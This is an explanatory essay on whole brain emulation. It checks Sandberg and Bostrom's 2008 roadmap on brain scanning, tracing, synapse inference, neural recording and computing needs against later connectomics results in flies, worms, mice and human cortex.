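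The biological theory remains a serious problem for criterion 6b and for anyone hoping to survive by uploading. Similar views exist outside philosophy. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap on preserving people for possible revival, describes a dispute between those who think an emulation need only capture what the brain's relevant components compute and those who think its hardware must have the same causal interactions as a brain. If the second group is right, an emulation on an ordinary computer could pass every test in criteria 1 to 5, but the person scanned would not have survived.

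## Scanning a brain

A scan should resolve the workshop's 5×5×50-nanometre voxels and record some chemistry, such as which ion channels and receptors each part of a cell contains. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first scans to be destructive, starting just after death or with a frozen brain. A dead brain does not move and tolerates any dose of radiation, and technicians can cut it until a microscope can reach every part.

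### Why not a living brain

A living brain moves with each heartbeat and breath. Sandberg and Bostrom cite measurements in cats, where each pulse shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres and each breath by 300 to 950 micrometres, with still periods as short as 5 to 20 milliseconds in between. The smallest of these shifts is about 20,000 times the width of the voxel they wanted. A scanner outside the head would also have to work across more than 150 millimetres without injuring the person or disturbing their mental state.

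Light does not carry an image far enough through tissue. X-rays do too much damage: yeast cells die above about a million photons per square micrometre, and an X-ray microscope that resolves 50 nanometres delivers more than that. That leaves magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which detects hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. Doubling its resolution leaves an eighth as much water in each voxel, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls eightfold. Water molecules also drift during the measurement, which rules out details smaller than about 7.7 micrometres under normal conditions. One group got below 4 micrometres with tiny coils and very strong magnetic gradients, but the scan took thirty hours, and the result was still hundreds of times too coarse. Freezing the brain would stop the drift and any other movement, but it would kill the patient.

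Other proposals would put instruments inside the head. In one, a trillion nanomachines would settle on or in the neurons and report their activity through a network of fibres. The fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the brain's normal blood volume, and might obstruct blood flow if they ran through the vessels. It is also unclear whether activity alone would reveal a brain's wiring and memories. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the prospects for non-destructive scanning "do not look good at present".

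Gradual replacement, the operation Moravec imagined, has all these problems too. Any machine that could do it could also do the easier job of dismantling a dead brain and recording the pieces. Sandberg and Bostrom still thought people might eventually prefer replacement if non-destructive scanning remained infeasible.

They also rejected rebuilding someone from a recording of everything they saw and did. A lifetime's recording would hold less than 2×10^14 bits. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, and specifying one synapse's target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits. On a naive count, the wiring therefore holds nearly twenty times as much information as the recording.

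### Which microscopes are fine enough

Since the thinnest fibres and synaptic protrusions are around 50 nanometres across, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a resolution of about 5 nanometres in at least two directions. They compared eighteen techniques, including these:

| Method | Resolution in 2008 |
|---|---|
| MRI, unfrozen tissue | Coarser than 5.5 micrometres |
| X-ray microtomography | 0.47 micrometres |
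| Knife-edge scanning (light microscope) | 0.3 × 0.5 micrometres |
| Array tomography, fluorescent stains | 50 × 200 × 200 nanometres |
| Soft X-ray microscopy | 30 nanometres |
| Block-face electron microscopy, diamond knife | 1–20 nanometres, in layers of 50–70 |
| Block-face electron microscopy, ion beam | 1–20 nanometres, in layers of 30–50 |
| ATLUM tape machine | 5 nanometres, in layers of 40 |

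The coarser methods are much faster. Knife-edge scanning, which slices and photographs tissue in one movement, could have scanned a mouse brain in about a hundred hours and produced only 15 terabytes of data. But each of its voxels has about 36,000 times the volume of the one Sandberg and Bostrom needed, so it can trace blood vessels and single cells but not synapses.

That left electron microscopes, which come in two kinds. A transmission microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice onto a screen, where a camera captures the whole picture at once. A scanning microscope sweeps a narrow beam over a surface and builds the picture point by point.

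Neither kind records much chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom found array tomography the most promising method for doing so. A technician lays ultrathin slices on glass, applies fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins, photographs the slices, washes the antibodies off and repeats the process with others. Finally, the technician stains the slices with metal and images them in an electron microscope. Each stain shows only its own target, so the method becomes impractical if an emulation needs data on many molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom thought existing microscopes already had enough resolution for level 5 and coarser levels. They thought better resolution would help little at finer levels, because a scan would have to map proteins and other molecules instead.

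### The block and the tape

In block-face imaging, a technician stains a small piece of tissue with heavy metal, hardens it in plastic and mounts it inside a scanning electron microscope. The electron beam sweeps the top face, and a detector collects the electrons that bounce back. A diamond knife or a beam of gallium ions then removes a layer some 30 to 70 nanometres thick, exposing the next face to image. This avoids handling slices, but it destroys each layer after imaging, so every layer has to be imaged at full resolution the first time, including parts that turn out not to matter. The stain also has to soak into a solid block, so staining is light and imaging is slow.

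Cutting slices first and imaging them later avoids both problems, but in 2008 it usually meant lifting each slice off a water bath by hand, with an eyelash. The Automatic Tape-Collecting Lathe Ultramicrotome (ATLUM), a prototype that Kenneth Hayworth and colleagues built at Harvard, collects the slices automatically. A block 1 to 2 millimetres wide and 10 millimetres long sits on a steel axle, which turns steadily against a diamond knife. Each turn shaves off one slice, while sensors hold the knife in position to within about 10 nanometres. The slice slides onto water behind the knife, where a moving plastic tape catches its front edge before the knife has finished cutting the back. Technicians can then stain the slices heavily, image any part of the tape and return to it later.

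Sandberg and Bostrom credit Hayworth with some of their text on electron microscopy, so it is not surprising that the ATLUM does well in their comparison. But other laboratories later adopted its tape.

### Two calculations

Sandberg and Bostrom worked through two scanning projects. The smaller was 10 cubic millimetres of visual cortex, where cells respond to edges at particular angles and neuroscientists had long argued about the wiring responsible. Resolving the question meant tracing parts of more than a hundred neurons, with thousands of synapses, across the block. A voxel of 5×5×50 nanometres has a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, and the block contains 10^19 of those, so:

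10^19 ÷ 1,250 = 8 × 10^15 voxels

Block-face microscopes read about 100,000 voxels a second. At that rate, scanning a brain would take 8×10^10 seconds, or roughly 2,500 years, which Sandberg and Bostrom give as "on the order of 2,000". The more heavily stained ATLUM slices allowed a million voxels a second, but the scan would still take more than 200 years.

They proposed imaging only part of the block in fine detail. The ATLUM produced a slice of 6.3 square millimetres every four minutes, so it could turn the block into some 32,000 slices in about three months. A researcher would survey the tape coarsely in a few days, find a target neuron, and then image finely only where its fibres led. If those regions made up a thousandth of the volume, the fine imaging would take months instead of centuries. At a million pixels a second, however, a three-day survey could cover all the slices only if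 each pixel were almost a micrometre wide, which is fine enough to find cell bodies but too coarse to follow fibres. The researcher would have to follow each fibre at high resolution from slice to slice, so the tracing would have to keep up with the microscope.

The larger project was a whole human brain, at 1.1×10^21 voxels. (Two pages later Sandberg and Bostrom give 1.4×10^21, which would need a brain of 1,750 cubic centimetres.) They assumed that only a tenth would need fine imaging, since microscopes could pass quickly over cell interiors and the long cables of white matter. A thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each, at a million voxels a second per beam, would read 10^12 voxels a second:

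1.1 × 10^20 ÷ 10^12 = 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about three and a half years

Slicing would take another thousand machines about as long.

The arithmetic is right, but it takes a good deal for granted:

- Engineers would build a thousand-beam microscope, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought possible within ten years. The semiconductor industry was already developing multi-beam machines to draw circuits on chips.
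- The slicing machines would run ten times faster than the prototype, and neither they nor the microscopes would ever stop.
- Software would pick out the important tenth of the brain while imaging was under way.
- Chemists could fix and stain a whole human brain evenly.
- Technicians could cut the brain into blocks without losing track of fibres at the edges. At the prototype's slice size, they would end up with more than four billion slices.
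- Shape would reveal most of what the model needs to know about function, since the calculation allows no time for chemical staining.

### What laboratories have scanned since

The first large brain to follow was a fruit fly's. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018), in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, cut one female's brain into 7,062 slices about 40 nanometres thick and imaged all but twelve. They used three transmission microscopes. Two had four fast cameras each and a quick-stepping stage, and the third had a robot to change the samples. A four-camera microscope could image a whole slice in less than seven minutes. Including the time spent changing samples, it captured about 27 million pixels a second, so one such microscope would need six or seven weeks to image the whole brain. The full set contains 21 million images, or 106 terabytes,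 and about 3% of the images were unusable. FlyWire, the complete wiring diagram published in 2024, is based on these images.

A project called MICrONS then imaged mouse cortex. *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits* (Yin, Brittain and colleagues, 2020) describes how six automated transmission microscopes imaged over a cubic millimetre of it in less than six months, from more than 26,500 slices. A tape carried the slices, with a window under each one to let electrons through. Yin and colleagues credit Hayworth with pioneering the tape, and Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested this adaptation in passing. The 2025 paper on the finished dataset, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, reports more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. It also links the images to recordings of about 75,000 neurons, made while the same mouse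 was alive.

The human sample was a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from a patient with epilepsy. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that a machine cut the sample into sections and collected them on tape, and that one scanning microscope with 61 beams imaged them in 326 days.

| Tissue | Volume | Raw images | Average imaging speed |
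|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | 0.02–0.08 mm³ (estimates vary) | 106 terabytes | About 27 million voxels a second, one microscope |
| Mouse cortex | About 1 mm³ | Over 2 petabytes | About 130 million, six microscopes |
| Human cortex | About 1 mm³ | 1–2 petabytes | Up to 70 million, one microscope |
| Human brain as planned in 2008 | 1.4 million mm³ | Not all to be kept | 1 trillion, 1,000 microscopes |

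The speeds for the two cortex samples are the amount of data divided by the time taken. Yin and colleagues rated their six microscopes at 600 million pixels a second, including overheads, but the cubic millimetre took more than four times as long as it would have at that speed. Slower cameras early in the project explain some of the difference. A plan that assumes microscopes never stop could easily be wrong by a similar factor.

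Sandberg and Bostrom correctly assumed that a single beam would image about a million voxels a second, which is roughly what the human-cortex machine averaged per beam. They overestimated how many beams a microscope would have. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) described the 61-beam instrument seven years after the roadmap, and by 2024 the largest model that Collins and colleagues mention had 91 beams.

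They calculate that one 61-beam microscope would need 1.05 million years to image a human brain. A thousand of them would cost about $4 billion and take more than a thousand years, about three hundred times Sandberg and Bostrom's figure. Having fewer beams accounts for a factor of about fifteen, and imaging everything at high resolution, as the human-cortex team did, accounts for another ten. Most of the rest comes from using smaller voxels. The factor of ten should be the easiest to eliminate, by imaging only selected regions at high resolution. *Large Volume Electron Microscopy and Neural Microcircuit Analysis* describes doing this on a small scale in rat cortex, with an overview at 100 to 200 nanometres per pixel, a second pass at 40 to 50, and a final pass at 4 in a chosen region only.

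Block-face imaging has remained slow. *A connectome of a learning and memory center* describes a run in which an ion-beam microscope took five weeks to image a piece of fly brain measuring 40×50×120 micrometres. The microscope imaged about 150,000 voxels a second, close to the roadmap's figure. At that rate, 10 cubic millimetres would take about 4,000 years.

In 2023 the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman and his partners received $33 million to start on a mouse connectome by imaging 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, as Global Neurology Academy's *Human Brain Seems Impossible to Map. What If We Started With Mice?* reports. They expected to collect 10,000 terabytes of images at 50 terabytes a day, according to Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning*. At that rate the imaging would take 200 days, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would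 take 200 years to image that volume in full.

Most of the complete brain maps are still of very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cubic millimetre of human cortex is 0.00007% of a brain. Several groups have imaged whole zebrafish larvae, which have about 100,000 neurons. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented that map in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the FlyWire images, is building a pipeline for smaller comparative projects, for researchers who lack the microscopes, rather than moving on to a bigger brain.

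### The price of a mouse

A mouse brain has a volume of 420 to 500 cubic millimetres. According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole one would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, producing 500 petabytes of data. E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops brain-mapping tools, uses $300 million in its 2024 adaptation of the estimate. Correcting errors in the software's tracing of neurons would cost many times more than the imaging. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

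The plan requires each microscope to image about 0.4 cubic millimetres a month. The 61-beam machine imaged less than 0.1 a month on human cortex, and each of the six microscopes used on mouse cortex imaged less than 0.03. Wellcome's figure therefore assumes better instruments, though one candidate comes close to the required speed. Engineers at Princeton have modified transmission microscopes to steer the beam across nine neighbouring tiles before the stage has to move. Collins and colleagues estimate that such a machine could image 0.3 cubic millimetres a month and would cost $500,000, so $100 million would buy 200 of them, enough to image a mouse brain in 0.69 years if they never stopped. At the 65% running time that the Princeton group expects, it would take a little over a year. Collins and colleagues estimate that the full project, with labour and data processing, would cost several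 hundred million dollars or more.

Slicing has kept up better than imaging. The windowed tape system collects over 4,000 slices of about a square millimetre a day. This is only slightly faster than the ATLUM, and one machine would take 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain. But laboratories have cut reliable slices nine times that size. If a machine could cut these larger slices at the same rate, it would exceed the tenfold speed-up in the roadmap, and a thousand such machines would slice a human brain in a little over two years.

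At 18-nanometre voxels, the raw images of a mouse brain take up 85.7 petabytes, which would fit on hard disks costing less than $1 million at 2023 prices. The same images of a human brain would need about $2.3 billion of disks. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at 10 nanometres would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, close to the billion terabytes (1 zettabyte) that Sandberg and Bostrom quoted in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom planned to avoid the cost by extracting the wiring as the images arrived and then deleting the images. This would be risky for a human brain, because technicians could not scan it again unless they kept the slices.

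### Light microscopes again

Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, so Sandberg and Bostrom saw them mainly as a way to test other parts of the process. They did not foresee expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, which enlarges the brain tissue. A technician soaks the tissue in a gel like the absorbent in a nappy and adds water, and the gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. After a sixteenfold expansion, points that were 12.5 nanometres apart are 200 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can separate them.

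Tavakoli and colleagues traced every neuron in a small piece of mouse cortex using LICONN, a method that expands the tissue sixteenfold. The piece measured 0.00095 cubic millimetres before expansion and took 6.5 hours to image. At that pace, one microscope would need 285 days per cubic millimetre. Collins and colleagues call this too slow for a mammalian brain, but it is slightly faster than the $4 million machine that scanned the human sample.

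Much faster microscopes light up a thin sheet of tissue at a time. Collins and colleagues estimate that 333 of them, for $100 million in total, could image an expanded mouse brain in about five days and a human brain in 34 years. No one has done this. They based the estimate on a microscope that had imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, too coarsely to show all the dendrites and synapses, and recalculated its speed for tissue with greater expansion. They also warn that nobody has a proper way to slice the tissue, before or after expansion, and that a human brain at 24-fold expansion could be more than 3.5 metres long. They think scanning a human brain might be possible in 25 to 50 years, but call this highly uncertain. They recommend exploring X-ray methods, which can image much thicker slices, before anyone spends heavily on a human brain.

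The stronger argument for light microscopy is that fluorescent labels can mark receptors and other proteins in expanded tissue, so a single scan could record part of what Sandberg and Bostrom wanted from array tomography. E11 Bio also uses labels to identify cells. It makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which software can use as a barcode to match fragments of the same cell. Barcodes might also allow larger voxels and faster scanning, though Collins and colleagues found no measurements of how much larger the voxels could be. Reading a barcode takes several rounds of imaging, which cancels some of the gain in speed.

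Mainly because of these methods, Asimov Press now estimates that a full map of a mouse brain would cost only about $100 million over five years. That is less than half of Wellcome's highest estimate for the imaging alone. But the same article later estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and the first human one about $100 billion.

### Preserving the tissue

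Scanning depends on how well the brain has been preserved and stained. The fixative has to hold every membrane and synapse in place, along with the molecules needed for the model, and the stain has to reach the centre. Sandberg and Bostrom gave this preparation only two paragraphs. In 2020, *The Mind of a Mouse*, by Abbott and colleagues, still listed evenly staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue and slicing it without loss among the hurdles to a mouse connectome. Collins and colleagues report that newer stains can penetrate a whole mouse brain, but a human brain is more than two thousand times larger.

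Even small samples can deteriorate. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* reports that blood vessels in the human cortex sample had collapsed and that the parts of glial cells surrounding the vessels had swollen.

The best result for a large brain came from people interested in long-term preservation. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, which Hayworth co-founded, awarded a prize for a pig brain that Robert McIntyre and colleagues had preserved. They pumped the fixative glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised pig, added antifreeze, and cooled the brain to about −135 °C, at which it turns to glass without forming ice. Electron microscope images showed fibres and synapses in good condition. This structure may be enough for level 4, but the images give much less evidence about the proteins and small molecules in the finer levels. The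 method also needs working blood vessels to carry the fixative, so in a person it would have to begin at the moment of death or just before.

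## Turning images into a working model

A finished scan would be an enormous set of images, which someone would still have to turn into a model that a computer could run. Sandberg and Bostrom called this step translation and placed it between scanning and simulation.

The first steps are fairly ordinary image processing. Software shifts, rotates and scales the image of each slice to align it with its neighbours, and may also have to correct for stretched or skewed tissue. It removes noise, such as marks left by a vibrating knife. Where tissue is missing, it fills the gap with the most likely contents, which for a large gap might be generic neurons with typical connections. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the worst losses at the edges of the blocks into which technicians cut the brain. One light-microscope scanner damaged strips between neighbouring columns of tissue that were up to 5 micrometres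 wide, a hundred times the width of the thinnest fibres. A long axon might cross many such strips. A brain patched with generic neurons might still work normally, but the patches would not reproduce anything specific to the person scanned.

The next step is to trace every cell from slice to slice. In 2008 people mostly did this by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so one person working 2,000 hours a year would need at least half a million years to trace it. Some programs joined up the edges in an image, and others started at one point in a fibre and followed it. But many modelled dendrites as plain cylinders and handled the small protrusions on them poorly.

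Software must then find the synapses. In electron microscope images, a chemical synapse shows up as a cluster of vesicles, the small sacs that hold neurotransmitter, beside a dark thickening of the membranes. Gap junctions, which link two cells electrically, are harder to see because the 2-nanometre gap between their membranes is narrower than the planned 5-nanometre voxels. These junctions seem to be relatively rare in mammals. The remaining steps are to sort the cells into types, estimate the numbers a model needs, and enter everything in a database.

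Sandberg and Bostrom expected few problems with the basic processing apart from its volume, and thought that better hardware would eventually remove any computing bottleneck. They were roughly right about the hardware. According to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, in 2022 a thousand graphics processors would have needed 226 years to process a scan of a mouse brain, and they would now need one or two years. But Sandberg and Bostrom did not estimate the human labour needed to correct the software's mistakes, although Merkle had raised the problem in 1989.

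### Proofreading

Tracing software makes two main kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so the map loses connections. A merge error joins two neurons, so the map gains connections that don't exist. Human proofreaders scroll through the images to find and correct both.

Asimov Press reports that proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, so the fly's 140,000 neurons would take 23 to 35 working years. Mammals are much harder. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says that experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the cubic millimetre of human cortex, and that a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate. Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons out of about 16,000 in that sample.

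Wellcome estimated the labour for a mouse brain at about 100,000 person-years and, according to Asimov Press, the cost at $7–21 billion. E11 Bio says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome, but the share is between 86% and 95% in its own breakdown, adapted from Wellcome's, which lists $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images, and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

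These estimates are uncertain. A total of 100,000 person-years allows about three hours for each of 70 million neurons, but Schons says that a complex mouse neuron can easily take 40 hours or more. If every neuron took 40 hours, the job would need 1.4 million person-years. The average must be lower, since not every neuron is complex, but it isn't well known because proofreaders have finished only a small fraction of the neurons even in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

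In May 2025 Google Research released a tool called PATHFINDER. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so that it learned how real neurons branch and curve. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the result looks, and the tool rejects unlikely joins. Asimov Press reports that this reduces human proofreading about eightyfold and gives a speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take about 3,300 working years, and a human brain some ten million. At the pay implied by Wellcome's figures, proofreading the mouse brain would cost roughly $230–700 million. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly conclude that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging.

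The total cost of reconstructing a neuron, including scanning, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues project that it will fall towards $1 by 2030. Schons puts the present cost of a mouse neuron above $1,000, so reaching $1 for mice would mean a thousandfold reduction in about four years. The $100 million mouse connectome that Asimov Press foresees would allow about $1.40 per neuron in total, which is plausible only if software does nearly all the proofreading. Many experts expect this soon, but PATHFINDER would not be enough at its reported speed.

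### What an image shows about function

Even with a perfect tracing of a brain, researchers could not simulate it without knowing how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits, and how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating these properties from images the "hardest and currently least understood" issue, and thought researchers needed at least a tentative answer before they could judge whether emulation was viable.

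A database of cortical neurons that the neuroscientist Henry Markram described in 2005 included 234 measurements of a neuron's geometry, 135 of its electrical responses and 51 of its genetic properties. A good scan would supply the geometry directly. The other 186 would have to be measured another way, or estimated using some reliable link between what a neuron looks like and what it does.

Some links between a synapse's appearance and its function were already known in 2008. Between 75% and 95% of synapses in the cortex have a prominent thickening on the receiving side, and these are mainly excitatory. The rest have a thin one and appear to be inhibitory. Large vesicles with dark cores tend to hold neuropeptides or transmitters such as dopamine, while small clear ones mostly hold the faster transmitters. Synapses also seem to change in size and curvature when they strengthen, so an image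 might show some trace of learning.

But many synapses are "silent" because they lack AMPA receptors, proteins that a synapse needs to pass on an ordinary signal. Stimulation can switch these synapses on. They look like any other synapse in an electron microscope image, so a model built from such images alone would treat them as working connections. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a scan might have to detect at least AMPA receptors, probably with the chemical stains of array tomography. Images also may not show how a whole cell behaves, since studies disagree on whether the shape of one class of cortical neuron predicts its firing pattern.

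Ion conductances, which measure how easily each kind of ion crosses a neuron's membrane, are another complication. Experiments with fitted models showed that different sets of conductances can produce the same activity, so a modeller might not need the neuron's true values. But the sets that work form fairly isolated groups, so averaging two good sets could easily produce a bad one, and most of the values have to be precise. Two sets that match in one experiment might also produce different activity in a situation that nobody tested, and an emulation has to behave properly in new situations.

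### Transmitters and synapse strength

Researchers have since made progress in identifying which transmitter a synapse releases. In insects, people cannot reliably tell this from electron microscope images. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to do it. Earlier laboratory work had identified the transmitters of some types of fly neuron. Because fly neurons are very similar from one animal to the next, the researchers could find the same types in the images and label their synapses. They trained the network on image cubes, 640 nanometres on a side and each centred on a synapse, to choose among six transmitters. They tested it on 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons left out of the training data.

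The network was right for 87% of individual synapses, and for 94% of neurons when its predictions for all of a neuron's synapses were put to a vote. In a second set of fly images the figures were 78% and 91%. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers trained and tested the network on different brain regions, which suggests that it had not simply learned to recognise where in the brain a synapse was.

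This impressive result answers part of the 2008 question for flies. But the errors must cluster in particular kinds of neuron, because if they were random, a vote among the 30 or more synapses that the test required would almost never go wrong. The network labelled only 33% of known serotonin cell types correctly across the whole brain, probably because the training data had so few of them. It also misclassified Kenyon cells, a large group of neurons involved in memory, as dopamine neurons. Eckstein and colleagues assumed one transmitter per neuron, but some neurons release several. A transmitter's effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors, which the network did not examine.

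Synapse strength was the other large gap. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, by Simone Holler and colleagues (2021), reported measurements from the cerebral cortex. According to the German science news service idw (2021), they showed that the size of a synapse directly determines how strongly it transmits. This is good news for emulation, because electron microscopes measure size well. But Kevan Martin, one of the researchers, said in the University of Zurich (2021) announcement that synapses are much more complex than neuroscientists had thought, and regulate their strength more dynamically. A synapse's size might therefore indicate its usual strength without showing how that strength changes with use, and a model needs both.

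### The worm atlas

None of these results tests whether a model with the right connections would produce the right activity. The best animal for testing this is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and whose wiring biologists have known since 1986. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated the neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded which others responded.

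Researchers bred worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow more brightly when active. Other fluorescent colours identified each neuron, so they could combine results from different animals. They held 113 worms still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. This gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron reliably affected the second.

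Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response. Signals can also travel by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues built a model that included every route. They used the number of synapses as the strength of each connection, and inferred from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The model was slightly better than chance at identifying the pairs with strong responses. Over all pairs, however, its agreement with the measured responses (R², where 1 is perfect) was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

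The researchers tested whether wrong guesses about strength and sign explained the poor agreement by fitting both to their own measurements, without adding any connection that the wiring lacked. Agreement improved but stayed poor. This result is worse for emulation than the first, because it suggests that better estimates for the known synapses would not have been enough.

Part of the explanation is volume transmission, the release of neuropeptides and other chemicals into the fluid between cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms with defects in this release, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better, though still badly. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, all weak, yet activating it produced strong responses in three kinds of neuron for which the model predicted none. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers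 found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, some of them in less than a second. The roadmap had listed this kind of signalling as only "somewhat likely" to matter.

Randi and colleagues also used their atlas to predict the spontaneous activity of unstimulated worms, and it did better than either the model or a plain count of synapses. Later modellers have used the atlas as a reference. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of part of the worm's movement circuit, in which the modellers stimulated each neuron in turn to make a similar map.

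The modified worms crawled at about a fifth of normal speed or less, so their nervous systems may not have been working normally. A model with different assumptions about timing might also have done better. It is unclear how much of this applies to mammals, because drifting chemicals may be slower or weaker over the distances in a larger brain, and most worm neurons don't fire the sharp electrical spikes that mammalian neurons use. The atlas is strong evidence that a scan of the wiring alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence against a scan that also records the chemistry well. Most of the 53 pairs have a matching peptide and receptor, so a scan that recorded those molecules might have predicted the connections.

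### Why recording moved to the centre

Sandberg and Bostrom noted that software could already fit a detailed model to one cell's measured responses to electric current, and hoped that large-scale experiments would link such measurements to something a scan could detect. They did not include recording from live neurons among their three capabilities, and expected the information about a particular brain to come from its scan.

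Zanichelli and colleagues instead list recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and building the model and giving it a body. They treat tracing as part of mapping, and estimating parameters as part of modelling. They want recordings to help set parameters that wiring doesn't determine, such as firing rates and synaptic properties. Researchers can also keep some recordings back and check whether the finished model predicts them.

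Hardware limits cannot explain why there is still no convincing emulation of a worm. According to Asimov Press, a single 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, far more than a worm has. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore conclude that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data. They also want more experiments like the worm atlas, because recordings alone can mislead when two neurons that fire together are both responding to a third.

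No one has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. Schons and Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for the best recordings:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About 50% | Mostly 10 images a second or fewer |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 70–80% | About 1 a second |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | About 1% | 8–12 a second |
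| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2% | 1–20 a second (accounts differ) |
| Human | 86 billion | Close to 0% (roughly 300–1,200 neurons) | Thousands of electrical readings a second |

The animal recordings come from microscopes that film fluorescent calcium indicators, which light up when a neuron is active. Schons thinks a recording should have more than 40 images a second and last for hours. Most last minutes and are much slower, so they miss many individual spikes. Electrodes are fast enough, but each one picks up only the neurons near it, and they damage the tissue they pass through.

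Brain size is not the only obstacle, as the table shows. Zebrafish larvae do well because they are transparent. The fly has a similar number of neurons, but they are packed so densely behind its eyes that microscopes cannot tell them apart at the speeds needed. The worm has the fewest neurons, but it bends and twists so much that software loses track of them.

Sampling a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion readings a second, but the best recordings so far produce between one million and 20 million. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data collection has improved about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take four to six decades. Schons guesses that it may happen late this century, if at all. It will probably never happen in people, because calcium imaging requires genetic modification and direct access to the brain.

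The new plan is to learn the link between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and apply it to brains they can only scan. The most advanced attempt uses a zebrafish larva. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 of its neurons during behavioural tasks and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Asimov Press reports that the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and that the team expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026. Comparing the diagram with the recordings should show how well this one animal's wiring predicts its activity.

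Applying the results to a mammal is the weakest part of the plan. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the link between a neuron's shape and its function might vary between species. They also noted that researchers can often find the same neuron in every individual of a small species, but that such neurons seem to be a minority in larger brains. Randi and colleagues could pool data from 113 worms, and Eckstein and colleagues could label fly synapses using data from other flies, only because the neurons matched. Researchers cannot match individual neurons in one person's cortex to those in another's.

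Asimov Press expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, which would make them generic models of a species, without any individual's memories or personality. A generic mouse emulation would be very useful to neuroscientists. To emulate a particular person, though, researchers would still have to work out from a dead brain what each of its synapses did.

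## Computing power and the dates derived from it

Once researchers have a model of a brain, they need a computer that can run it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power was the easiest part of the project to forecast, and it is the only part for which they gave dates. Their calculation is short enough for anyone to repeat. Several of its steps are wrong, but the errors affect the result less than one might expect.

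### How much computing a brain needs

At each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied three numbers: how many things the model has to track, how many arithmetic operations it takes to update one of them, and how many updates it needs each second. The product is a speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. For memory, they multiplied the number of things by the bytes each takes up. These are some of their figures for a human brain running in real time:

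| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per update | Updates per second | Speed (FLOPS) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^13 connections between groups of neurons | 1 | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables in each | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
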